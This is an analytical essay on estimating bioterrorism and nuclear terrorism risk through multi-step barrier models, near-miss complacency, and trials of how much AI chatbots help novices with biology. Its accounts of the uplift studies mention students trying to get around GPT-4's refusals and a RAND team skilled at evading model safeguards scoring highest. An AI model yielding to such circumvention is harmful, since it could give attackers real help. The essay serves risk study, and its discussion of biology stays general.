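Esvelt and Montague reach different conclusions, but both think the hard part is knowing what will spread. Esvelt also doubts that most people who want mass death could do original research. They disagree about whether each attacker has to solve the problem separately. Montague thinks that anyone who develops a new organism has to test it, while Esvelt thinks that one laboratory could do the work once, for peaceful reasons, and everyone else could copy the result.

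Whether the bottleneck is skill or information affects how quickly the danger rises, as well as how far. Skill passes from person to person, so a shortage of it probably wears away over years, whereas missing information can become available to everyone on the day it is published. Montague replies that a published organism would no longer be new to defenders, and so would do less harm. Esvelt doubts that defenders could make and distribute vaccines in time, and neither has persuaded the other.

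More recent work hasn't settled the matter. In 2025, Righetti still treated laboratory skill as a barrier and noted that experts disagree about how seriously to take the threat, especially from lone attackers. According to the 2026 paper on the protein-design model ESM3, the model could ease four of seven steps. If one step is a severe bottleneck, whether ESM3 eases that step matters much more than how many steps it eases.

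Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, Sandberg's co-author on the chain model. They welcome AI companies' work on pandemics but say the field concentrates on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglects states and organised groups. Their criticism makes most sense if an individual still cannot carry out some necessary step.

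Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that it is hard to identify the barriers, and harder to tell whether AI is lowering them. This uncertainty is itself a reason for concern, because a small doubt about which step is the bottleneck can raise the estimated chance of success ninetyfold. Suppose one of the six steps in the opening example has just disappeared. An analyst who is certain that the hard step is still in place would put the chance of success at 0.07 per cent. An analyst who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the hard step was the one that disappeared would average over both possibilities and put it at about 6 per cent.

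### Mueller's twenty barriers

Anyone who multiplies the chances at each step also has to decide how many steps there are. The best-known calculation of this kind is about nuclear terrorism and comes from the political scientist John Mueller, whose book *Atomic obsession* (Mueller, 2010) argues against nuclear alarm. He supposes that terrorists have to overcome twenty barriers. If they have an even chance at each, they will overcome all twenty about once in a million attempts (0.5^20, or 1 in 1,048,576).

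The one-in-a-million figure illustrates what fairly generous odds would imply, and Mueller's own estimate is lower. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, give it as one in three billion, which is roughly the chance of clearing twenty barriers if the chance at each is one in three. In a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, Mueller uses no such figure and writes only of "a considerable series of difficult hurdles" that terrorists must clear in sequence. Kwok, in a paper held by the University of Ottawa, traces the twenty steps to the analyst Michael Levi, whom Mueller cites. However, Downes and Hobbs say Levi assesses a country's defences as one layered system, which is a different method.

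Downes and Hobbs compare Mueller's figure with that of Graham Allison, a Harvard professor who thought an attack more likely than not. They present both as annual probabilities and find a gap of up to nine orders of magnitude. But multiplying the probabilities of overcoming each barrier gives the chance that one attempt succeeds, and an annual figure also requires the number of attempts each year. Allison, as Mueller quotes him, was talking about "the decade ahead", and even odds over ten years come to about 7 per cent a year. The gap is still enormous, but part of it comes from comparing a chance per attempt with a chance per decade.

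Small changes to the assumptions make a great difference to Mueller's result:

| Assumption | Chance of clearing every barrier |
|---|---|
| Twenty barriers, even chance at each | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| Twenty barriers, one chance in three at each | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| Two independent ways past each barrier, each with an even chance | 1 in 315 |
| Three independent tries at each barrier, each with an even chance | 1 in 14 |
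| Half of groups pass each barrier nine times in ten, half one time in ten | 1 in 16 |
| Forty barriers, even chance at each | 1 in 1.1 trillion |

### Correlated steps

The row with two kinds of group deserves the most attention, because an average group still has an even chance at every barrier. The result rises about 64,000-fold only because the same groups tend to pass every time. Half of all groups would pass the twelfth barrier, but among those that have already passed eleven, the share is about nine in ten. To calculate the chance of passing every barrier, an analyst needs to multiply figures of the second kind. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) makes the same point about event trees, the branching diagrams that risk analysts use for such problems, in which the probability on each branch depends on what happened on the branches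 before it.

Tacit knowledge is a likely source of this correlation. A group without practical skill will fail at several steps for the same reason, so what looks like five barriers may be one. A tool that supplied the skill would then lower all five together, and the risk could rise much faster than expected by an analyst who treated the steps as independent.

Correlation between steps can also make a plan harder. A column in Townhall (2011), an American conservative website, argues, following Mueller, that each step brings in more people who might talk, back out or make a mistake. A group that has passed ten barriers may therefore be easier to catch at the eleventh than a group that started there. Multiplying the separate chances of passing each step would then overstate the danger.

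### Retries and other routes

After the Irish Republican Army (IRA) failed to kill Margaret Thatcher, it declared that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always. The Townhall column reports that Mueller makes the opposite point about a nuclear attack, which would require everything to go right for the terrorists, so that a single failure would be enough for everyone else to escape. Both statements can be true because Mueller's is about a single attempt, while the IRA's is about repeated attempts.

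An actor with a 5 per cent chance per attempt has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, because 1 − 0.95^10 is about 0.40. NDU Press (2018) uses a similar calculation to explain why the investor Warren Buffett thought nuclear terrorism virtually inevitable: a 10 per cent chance each year becomes 99.5 per cent over 50 years. Both calculations assume that the outcome of each attempt or year is independent of the others. If 5 per cent instead means that one group in twenty will always succeed and the rest will always fail, a group's chance of success is still 5 per cent after ten attempts.

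Repeating the whole chain a hundred times does little to weaken Mueller's argument, since it raises a one in a million chance of success only to one in ten thousand. Repeating single steps matters far more. As the table shows, three tries at each barrier raise the chance to about 7 per cent. Repeated tries are more realistic at some steps than at others. A failed experiment in a private laboratory may only cause a delay, but Mueller expects a discovered theft of nuclear material to set off an immediate pursuit, which would probably end the attempt.

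Attackers can also go around a barrier. Downes and Hobbs cite research finding that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but led terrorists to turn to hostage-taking and assassination, with a similar loss of life. They object that event trees come from engineering, where parts such as valves don't change their behaviour in response to safety measures. Terrorists do adapt, and they needn't follow the steps in a fixed order. Mueller does consider several routes to a nuclear weapon in the Cato chapter, and finds each very unlikely.

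### The multiple-stage fallacy

The forty-barrier row shows that the result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the barriers. If an analyst splits each of the twenty barriers in two and gives each half an even chance, the overall chance falls a further millionfold, although nothing about the terrorists has changed. To keep the overall chance the same, each half would need a chance of about 71 per cent, the square root of one half.

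Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and reasoning, calls this error the *multiple-stage fallacy*. A person can make almost anything seem improbable by listing enough stages, especially if they are reluctant to give any stage a chance near 100 per cent and forget that there may be other routes to the outcome. Yudkowsky's example was a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove a 2 per cent forecast wrong, but Trump's success at the early stages was good evidence about his chances at the later ones.

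Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is sound if the numbers are right. People also make the opposite mistake of overestimating the chance that a whole series of events will happen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman noted this tendency in 1974, and it is one reason project plans are so often too optimistic. Listing the steps corrects for it, but the result depends on differences in probability that nobody can judge reliably. Twenty barriers at 50 per cent give one in a million, but twenty at 89 per cent give one in ten. For an attack that has never happened, little evidence shows which figure is closer.

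Downes and Hobbs conclude that numerical estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism are misleading, and that models are more useful for finding out where experts disagree. This seems right for the overall risk, but comparisons between steps are more reliable, because an analyst may be able to tell that one step is far harder than another without knowing the exact chance of success at either.

The total probability may also matter less than the argument over it suggests. *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* argues that an attack would be so terrible that the difference between a 1 per cent and a 20 per cent chance is relatively unimportant to how governments should respond. That reasoning works within this range, but it doesn't cover the difference between 1 per cent and one in a million, and correlation and retries can change the estimate by that much.

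### Steps that defenders add

Defenders can also add steps that an attacker must complete. Companies that make synthetic DNA to order, for example, can screen both the order and the customer. Esvelt estimates that secure and universal screening could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. If technology removed all five easy steps in the opening example and screening then cut the chance of success by a factor of a hundred, the risk would fall to about a sixtieth of its original level.

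Whether that estimate applies depends on who the attackers are. Montague sees little benefit in screening, because any organisation that could afford his testing programme could easily get around screening. He would rather have such groups buy from ordinary suppliers, where they leave records that intelligence agencies can find. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* favours screening because it attributes most of the danger to people with few resources, whom an extra obstacle is more likely to stop. Each position could be reasonable for a different threat, so a government unsure which it faces has grounds to pay for both screening and intelligence work.

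CSET recommends safeguards at several steps, so that one can stop what another misses. The safeguards' effects multiply only if they fail for different reasons. Two checks against the same list of suspicious customers would miss the same people, so the second would stop hardly anyone the first did not.

Coverage matters just as much. Suppose screening stops 99 per cent of dangerous orders wherever a supplier uses it, and attackers choose suppliers at random. If half of the market screens, a dangerous order's chance of getting through falls only by about half. If nine-tenths screens, the chance falls to about a ninth of what it would be without screening. Bringing in the last tenth cuts it by another factor of about eleven, and by even more if attackers look for suppliers that don't screen.

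## How gradual change creates false reassurance

The fourth premise is that people judge a danger largely by the harm they have seen so far. The best evidence for this comes from spaceflight and storms, where people take similar risks many times and see how each one ends. Biological attacks are too rare for that kind of study, but researchers can examine how people respond to tests of the technology. Since 2023, several groups have tested whether AI chatbots help with the biology. Early tests comparing chatbots with the internet found no clear benefit, and some readers took that as a sign of safety.

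### Risks that end well

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University ran experiments on *near misses*, events that could have ended in disaster but didn't because of luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked people, including NASA staff, to assess a fictional manager who had launched an unmanned spacecraft without investigating a possible design flaw. Participants read either that the mission went well, that it failed, or that the flaw caused a problem but the craft survived because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. The manager made the same decisions in every version, yet participants rated him about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free success.

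In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a simulated Mars rover on through bad weather. The forecast gave a 95 per cent chance of a severe sandstorm, which had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels. Half of the participants learned that the rover had come through earlier sandstorms unharmed, and three-quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13 per cent of those who knew nothing about earlier storms. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen give these figures in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011).

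A rover that has survived many storms may be sturdier than its makers thought, so a good record can be a sound reason to lower an estimate of risk. But both groups put the risk at 40 per cent when asked. The record had made people more comfortable with the risk without changing their estimate of it. If the same happens with biological threats, publishing better estimates won't be enough to end complacency.

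People can take a near miss as evidence that a system is robust or that it nearly failed. In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon found that people became more cautious when the description of a near miss stressed how close the disaster had come.

### Normalization of deviance

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, traces a similar process at NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets. Both came to accept damage to the rubber seals whose failure later destroyed *Challenger*. The original design allowed for no damage. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one of the seals. Engineers investigated, calculated that the seal could survive much worse, noted the second seal behind it, and judged the risk acceptable. When some later flights came back with worse damage, the engineers widened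 the range they considered normal.

Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. A group departs slightly from its own standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. This can happen without anyone being reckless. The engineers she studied followed the rules and analysed the damage each time, and each decision differed only slightly from the last.

The burden of proof also shifted. The night before *Challenger*'s last launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. Managers pressed them for evidence that a cold launch would be unsafe, but their data only suggested this and didn't prove it. Thiokol's management overruled them. The seals failed the next morning, and seven astronauts died.

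### A danger without near misses

In *A Policymaker's Guide to Bioterrorism and What to Do About It* (2009), Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, warned officials against complacency about bioterrorism. He thought the scarcity of past attacks was a poor reason for comfort while the means of attack were spreading. His warning is an experienced official's judgement about this danger, but it doesn't measure how common such complacency is or how much it affects decisions.

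The experiments and the *Challenger* case are much better evidence of complacency, but they concern a different situation. Dillon and Tinsley's participants knew that the rover had driven through storms, and NASA's engineers could examine the eroded seals. If a technology makes one step of a biological attack easier and nobody attempts the attack, there is no near miss or damage to examine.

This difference could make complacency weaker or stronger. People who have never seen a risk turn out well may have less reason to feel safe. But they also have no visible warning, such as a damaged seal, to alarm them, and Tinsley and Dillon's later work suggests that caution depends on reminders of vulnerability. Neither line of research shows which effect is larger when the record is empty.

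Vaughan's account applies best to decisions that organisations make repeatedly, such as when a laboratory decides whether to publish a method slightly more sensitive than its last, or an AI company decides whether to release a slightly more capable model. If nothing bad follows, each decision becomes the standard for the next. But a published method may take years to contribute to harm, whereas a shuttle seal failed or held within minutes. A year without apparent harm after publication is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a successful shuttle flight was.

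### The AI studies of 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported the hundred-person experiment that Walsh later used in his calculation. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and fifty were students with at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The experts had a special version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version, and some spent a good deal of time trying to get around its refusals.

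Specialists who didn't know which participants had used the model marked the written answers out of ten for accuracy. On average, experts with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain both.

That verdict depended partly on the statistical method. Comparing many scores will turn up some large differences by chance, so the researchers required stronger evidence for each one. OpenAI noted that the difference in total accuracy would have counted as significant if the researchers had tested nothing else. Such corrections guard against false alarms but miss more real effects. The company pointed out that for a warning system, a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. It also acknowledged that a study of this size could detect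 only very large effects.

The researchers found that much of the dangerous information was already easy to find online. Since bioterrorism was still rare, they thought the bottleneck was more likely to be access to a laboratory or practical expertise. They also thought a change in access to physical technology could significantly alter the risk. If they were right, the small benefit from GPT-4 was reassuring only while the physical steps stayed hard.

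Teams in RAND's study put more effort into each plan, but there were far fewer plans to compare. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest compared 12 teams of three researchers who played attackers. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two AI models from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours per member. Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility, and the study combined these scores into a single viability score.

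Teams with a model averaged 3.30, and teams without one averaged 3.52. The 0.22-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). None of these teams produced a plan good enough to serve as a basis for an effective attack.

Mouton and colleagues estimated that their study could have detected a difference of about one point, and that detecting 0.22 points would have taken a sample ten times as large. One point is more than a quarter of the internet-only average, and the study could easily have missed a smaller benefit, such as half a point. The make-up of the teams seemed to matter more than AI access. Three additional teams all had AI access. Two of them had little knowledge of biology and scored near the bottom, while the third, whose members were skilled at getting around models' safeguards, scored highest. The researchers attributed that team's success mainly to careful reading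 of scientific papers. Its plan also went through a less demanding review.

The study found that planning such an attack was beyond the models of 2023, but it did not measure how far beyond, which is its most important caveat. The same scores could have come from models ten years away from being useful or from models one year away. The researchers wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

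They also used historical data to interpret their findings. A database covering 50 years of terrorism lists 209,706 attacks, including 36 with biological weapons, which had a median death toll of zero. They took this as a sign that biological attacks are fundamentally difficult. This is a reasonable use of the record, but it shows that even careful analysts who know the technology is changing use past harm to judge how hard an attack is.

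In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues reviewed these studies and a few others. Every study in their table that compared AI with the internet and gave enough detail found no statistically significant benefit. Anthropic, another AI company, reported a "minor uplift" from one of its models but did not publish the full method. Three of the four studies in the table involved the same contractor, so any weakness in its approach could have affected all three.

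The review found that popular concern exceeded what the evidence supported. It recommended studying the whole process, including access to materials, skills and laboratories, because it identified no experiment that connected better information to success at the later steps. It also described dismissing the possibility of future risk as irresponsible.

The reviewers prefaced their conclusion with the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which places the burden of proof on those who see a danger. OpenAI's remark about missed dangers implies the opposite. Both positions are defensible, because a scientist deciding what to believe can wait for strong evidence, while a company deciding whether to release a model has to choose before that evidence is available, much as Thiokol did.

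### The case against early regulation

*The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, published in April 2024 by the American technology-policy research group ITIF, argues that early proposals to regulate AI would have seriously stifled innovation without addressing the biological danger. In 2023, experts had warned that chatbots could make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy". Some legislators proposed a federal agency with broad powers over AI developers, and some experts wanted to ban open models, which anyone can download and run. A few months later, the first controlled studies found little or no benefit to attackers.

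This argument has considerable merit. A ban on open models would have done immediate harm, mostly to people with harmless purposes, and the alarming early experiment lacked a comparison with the internet. ITIF also favours biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses. Such rules, including DNA screening, can stop an attacker who learned from either a textbook or a chatbot, so they are worth having even if forecasts about AI prove wrong.

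The argument is weaker where it relies on a failure to find a benefit as proof that there was none. ITIF quotes RAND as concluding that the models of the time "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor, a firmer claim than any in the conclusions of Mouton and colleagues. Even if the claim was true of the models of 2023, it is weak evidence about later ones. A government could reasonably have rejected a ban in 2024 and still paid for larger studies, repeated with each new generation of models.

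The episode also complicates the fourth premise. Experts and politicians became alarmed in 2023 although nobody had used a chatbot to cause biological harm, and some relaxed in 2024 because of test results rather than another year without an attack. Experiments can therefore give people false reassurance, just as the historical record can.

### The change in 2025

The 2024 results come from models that are now several generations old, and the models' developers soon stopped relying on such results. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice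 cause severe biological harm.

Unlike NASA's managers, both companies added safeguards because they couldn't show that a model was safe, without waiting for proof that it was dangerous. No attack had prompted them. This is evidence against a strong version of the fourth premise, in which people respond only to harm they have seen. But both companies had been testing for exactly this danger, and their actions can't show how governments or the public would respond.

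### The laboratory trial

None of the early studies tested whether AI helped anyone do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the first large trial that did. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five harmless tasks that resemble parts of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use AI models as well. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had their safety filters switched off.

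Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and could try each task as often as they liked, but they received no technical instruction. The main question was how many would complete the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

The results for single tasks look somewhat better for AI. A ratio above 1 in the table means the AI group succeeded more often, and the interval is the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data.

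| Task | Success with AI divided by success without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preparatory task | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| First central task | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Second central task | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Third central task | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measurement task | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three central tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant on its own. The first central task came closest to significance, with 69 per cent of the AI group and 55 per cent of the internet group completing it. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

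Much of this is consistent with AI giving people a modest benefit that was seldom enough for them to finish. Participants who used AI found it less helpful as the weeks passed, and both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model. The models often suggested the wrong materials for the second central task, the only one on which the AI group did worse. Practical skills that people learn by watching may still be hard to learn from a chatbot.

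The trial was somewhat reassuring. Before it began, experts and experienced forecasters expected 27 per cent of the AI group, or about 21 people, to complete the central tasks, but only four did. Their forecast for the internet group, 12 per cent, was also too high. These errors support ITIF's view that policymakers should be wary of expert predictions about AI and biology. But five novices completed all three central tasks in eight weeks with only the internet and a good laboratory, so some novices could overcome the barrier even without AI.

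### What a null result can hide

So few people finished that comparing four with five reveals very little. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have done better than the other. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. A doubling would have meant roughly 12 per cent of participants finishing instead of 6.6 per cent. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how AI models should refuse dangerous biological requests, also notes that the high failure rates in both groups weakened the trial.

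A much larger trial would help. Suppose AI raises the chance of completing the central tasks by about a third, from 6.6 to 8.7 per cent. Researchers would need about 2,700 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting that effect with the trial's statistical test, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. If half of the internet group normally succeeded, detecting the same proportional improvement would take only about 160 people in each group.

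The problem is worse for a longer chain. Suppose a hundred novices each attempt the chain of six equal steps once, again with a one in ten chance of success at every step.

| Steps still hard | Chance that at least one of 100 novices finishes |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 1 | More than 99.9% |

A tool that removed the first three steps would make each novice a thousand times more likely to finish, but in a trial of a hundred people there would still be a 90 per cent chance that nobody succeeded. The researchers would probably report no difference between people with the tool and people without it. They would be unlikely to see even one success until the tool had removed a fourth step. The trial would give false reassurance for the same reason as the watchman's empty record.

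A test in which nobody completes the whole chain is therefore weak evidence about how quickly the danger is growing, but better evidence about its present level. If nobody in a group of a hundred finishes, the average chance of success for people like them is probably below about 3 per cent. Whether that is low enough depends on how many people would try and how much harm each could do.

### Why the gains can't simply be multiplied

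Single tasks are easier to study than the whole sequence, so researchers may be tempted to measure the gain on one task and multiply. Using a statistical model chosen after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. If a chain had five independent tasks and AI made success at each 1.4 times as likely, completing all five would be about 5.4 times as likely (1.4^5).

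The range is too wide for that figure to mean much. A factor of 0.74 at every task would cut the overall chance by nearly four-fifths, while a factor of 2.62 would raise it more than a hundredfold. Under the model, the probability that AI helps with a typical task is about 86 per cent, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

A more basic problem is that 1.42 is the wrong figure to multiply. As with Mueller's barriers, the right figure for each task is the effect on people who have already passed the earlier ones. The 1.42 estimate is for a typical task across everyone in the trial, including people who would never have got that far. The tasks were also not independent, because some participants were more skilled than others and people could start the third central task only after succeeding at the first.

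The same model estimated the effect on completing all three central tasks as a factor of 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the gains for each task would have given 1.42^3, or about 2.9, which considerably overstates the combined gain in this trial.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 100 people out of 1,000 pass every task with or without AI. The other 900 pass each task 5 per cent of the time without AI and 10 per cent with it.

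- On a single task, AI raises the number of successes from 145 to 190, a factor of 1.31.
- Over three tasks, it raises the number of people who finish from 100.1 to 100.9, a factor of 1.01.

Nearly everyone who finishes would have done so anyway, so the average gain is close to zero. Among the other 900, the chance of finishing has risen eightfold, but in a trial of 1,000 people that adds less than one success. If a million people like them tried, the number who finished would rise from 125 to 1,000. The small average gain in the trial could therefore hide a large gain among the weakest actors, who matter most once a chain becomes short, though the published figures don't show whether it did.

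The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to join the tasks into a complete project. However, they made it harder by forbidding participants to study outside the sessions, and many participants made limited use of the models (40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image). Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them are likely to improve.

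### Later trials and the moving baseline

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI helps more with computer work than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. It also mentions an analysis arguing that laboratory trials understate the risk because the need for practical skill is less of a barrier than many people think.

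Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing figures from such different studies, and accuracy on a computer task is not the chance of completing an attack. Still, a large gain at the digital steps and little visible gain in the laboratory roughly match what the chain model predicts while hard steps remain. We would see the same pattern if the laboratory steps were going to stay hard for decades, and the trials so far can't show whether they will.

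Companies continue to draw firm conclusions from small studies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The trial involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result. Reflection cited the small sample and one extreme score, then concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". Those limitations are reasons to say the answer is unknown. Reflection acknowledges that the trial couldn't capture practical skill and says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

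The trial tested whether Beam helped novices more than the rival model Kimi K3 did. That is a sensible comparison for a company deciding whether its own release would add to the danger, but it doesn't measure how much AI helps compared with having no AI. Suppose that each new model makes success 10 per cent more likely than the last. No company would find a material difference between its model and the one before, yet after ten models the chance of success would be 2.6 times as high. As with the shuttle's seals, each comparison would start from whatever people had most recently accepted.

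A comparison group without AI would reveal the accumulated change, but such groups are becoming harder to arrange. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools, including the AI summaries that now appear in ordinary search results, on participants' devices and on the laboratory's network. Four of the 76 people in their internet group still reported using AI occasionally.

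## What a period without incidents shows

Trials have left much unsettled, so people often turn to the historical record. Twenty years without a certain kind of attack is evidence about how likely one was during that time, but much weaker evidence about how many hard steps remain. It can't show what will happen when another step becomes easy.

### The rule of three

Doctors face the same problem when a new treatment hasn't yet harmed anyone. In 1983, James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand gave them a quick way to estimate how large the risk might still be. Under this *rule of three*, if a complication has not occurred in n patients, its true rate is probably no higher than 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in a series of keyhole operations.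 After 100 operations without a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3 per cent.

The rule also applies to years without attacks. Suppose attacks happen independently at a constant average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in n years is then e^(−r × n), which falls to 5 per cent when r × n is about 3. Any rate above 3/n would make n quiet years less than 5 per cent likely, so 3/n is the upper limit at the 95 per cent level. After twenty quiet years, the limit is 0.15 attacks a year, or one every six or seven years.

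The figure of 0.15 is an upper limit, not an estimate, so the true rate could be far below it, or zero. It also depends on the choice of the 95 per cent confidence level, which is a convention. The same twenty years give a limit of 0.23 at the 99 per cent level and 0.035 at the 50 per cent level.

Limits are also hard to combine. Suppose ten countries have each gone twenty years without an attack. The limit for each is 0.15 attacks a year, and adding them gives 1.5 for the group. But the group has also gone twenty years without an attack, so its limit should be 0.15. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule because its pessimism compounds in this way, and proposes a different formula for comparing risks.

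For a technology that keeps changing, the bigger problem is assuming a constant rate. Twenty years without an attack limit the expected total for the whole period to about three. That total could come from a steady rate of 0.15 attacks a year, or from a rate of zero for nineteen years and three in the twentieth. Either would produce twenty quiet years 5 per cent of the time. If the rate may have been rising, the record is therefore consistent with a rate much higher than 0.15 in the latest year, and it sets no limit for a later year in which another technical barrier has fallen.

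The rule is most useful when conditions have stayed similar for a very long time. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, so the rule puts the natural risk of extinction below 0.15 per cent a century. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a similar limit of 0.1 per cent, based on how long humanity and similar species have lasted. David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, quotes Ord's reservation about applying this to pandemics. People now live closer together and travel more, but they have better medicine, so Ord finds it hard to know whether the risk has risen or fallen overall. He still thinks the long record is strong evidence against a high risk of extinction from natural pandemics, but no comparable record exists for engineered ones.

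### Waiting for the first success

The three-group example shows how a changing rate affects the record of incidents. If one actor in 1,000 tries each year, and one of the six steps disappears every five years, the expected number of successes a year is a thousandth of the totals calculated earlier.

| Steps left | Successes a year | Average wait at that rate | Chance of none in these five years | Chance of none since the start |
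|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0061 | 165 years | 97% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.0086 | 116 years | 96% | 93% |
| 4 | 0.021 | 48 years | 90% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.16 | 6.3 years | 45% | 38% |
| 2 | 2.6 | 4.6 months | about 2 in a million | about 1 in a million |

After fifteen years, the rate has more than tripled, but there is still an 84 per cent chance that nobody has succeeded. After twenty years, that chance is 38 per cent. If nobody has succeeded by then, an analyst who applied the rule of three would get an upper limit of 0.15 a year, slightly below the true rate of 0.16. When the next step disappears, the rate rises to 2.6 a year, about seventeen times the analyst's limit.

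In this example, the period without incidents would probably end before the steep rise. There is a 62 per cent chance of at least one success in the first twenty years, most likely in the last five. In the remaining 38 per cent of cases, the steep rise comes as a complete surprise, which happens often enough to matter.

These odds depend heavily on how many people try. If only one actor in 10,000 tried each year, the chance of twenty years without an incident would be 91 per cent, and the rate of incidents would then rise to 0.26 a year. Fewer attempts make a long period without incidents more likely, but they also reduce the danger that follows.

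People also misread average waits. With four steps left, the average wait is 48 years, but there is a 10 per cent chance of a success in the next five years. If the rate stays the same, thirty years without a success neither raise nor lower the chance of one in the five years that follow.

### What the quiet years rule out

In practice we don't know the rate, so a quiet period can change our estimate of it. We can calculate how much it should change with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. To compare two explanations, we divide the chance of a quiet period under the first by its chance under the second, then multiply our previous odds in favor of the first by the result.

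Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that six steps remain or that four do, and five years pass without a success. The chance of that is 97 per cent with six steps and 90 per cent with four. The ratio is 1.08, so the analyst's confidence that six steps remain should rise only from 50 to 52 per cent. If the alternative were three steps instead of four, the ratio would be 2.2, and confidence should rise to 68 per cent.

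| Alternative to six steps | Factor by which five quiet years favour six | Quiet years needed for a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps | 1.01 | 890 |
| Four steps | 1.08 | 155 |
| Three steps | 2.2 | 15 |
| Two steps | 425,000 | 0.9 |

A quiet period is very strong evidence that the danger hasn't already arrived. If only two steps remained, we would have expected thirteen successes in five years, so seeing none practically rules that out. But a quiet period is weak evidence about whether the danger is one or two steps away, because we might well have seen no successes with three steps remaining or with four.

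A period without incidents is no evidence about when the next technical barrier will fall. The incident-free period so far is equally likely whether the barrier will fall next year or never, so the Bayes factor between those two hypotheses is 1, however long the period has lasted.

Suppose an analyst initially thinks it equally likely that two, three, four, five or six steps remain. The average across these possibilities is 0.56 expected successes a year. After five quiet years, the possibility that only two steps remain is practically ruled out, and the average falls to 0.03. The analyst is right to be reassured, since the estimate has fallen more than seventeenfold. But if one more step then disappears, the estimate rises to 0.41, nearly back to where it began. Almost all of this new estimate comes from the possibility that only three steps remained before the change, which the quiet years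 had reduced only from 20 to 14 per cent.

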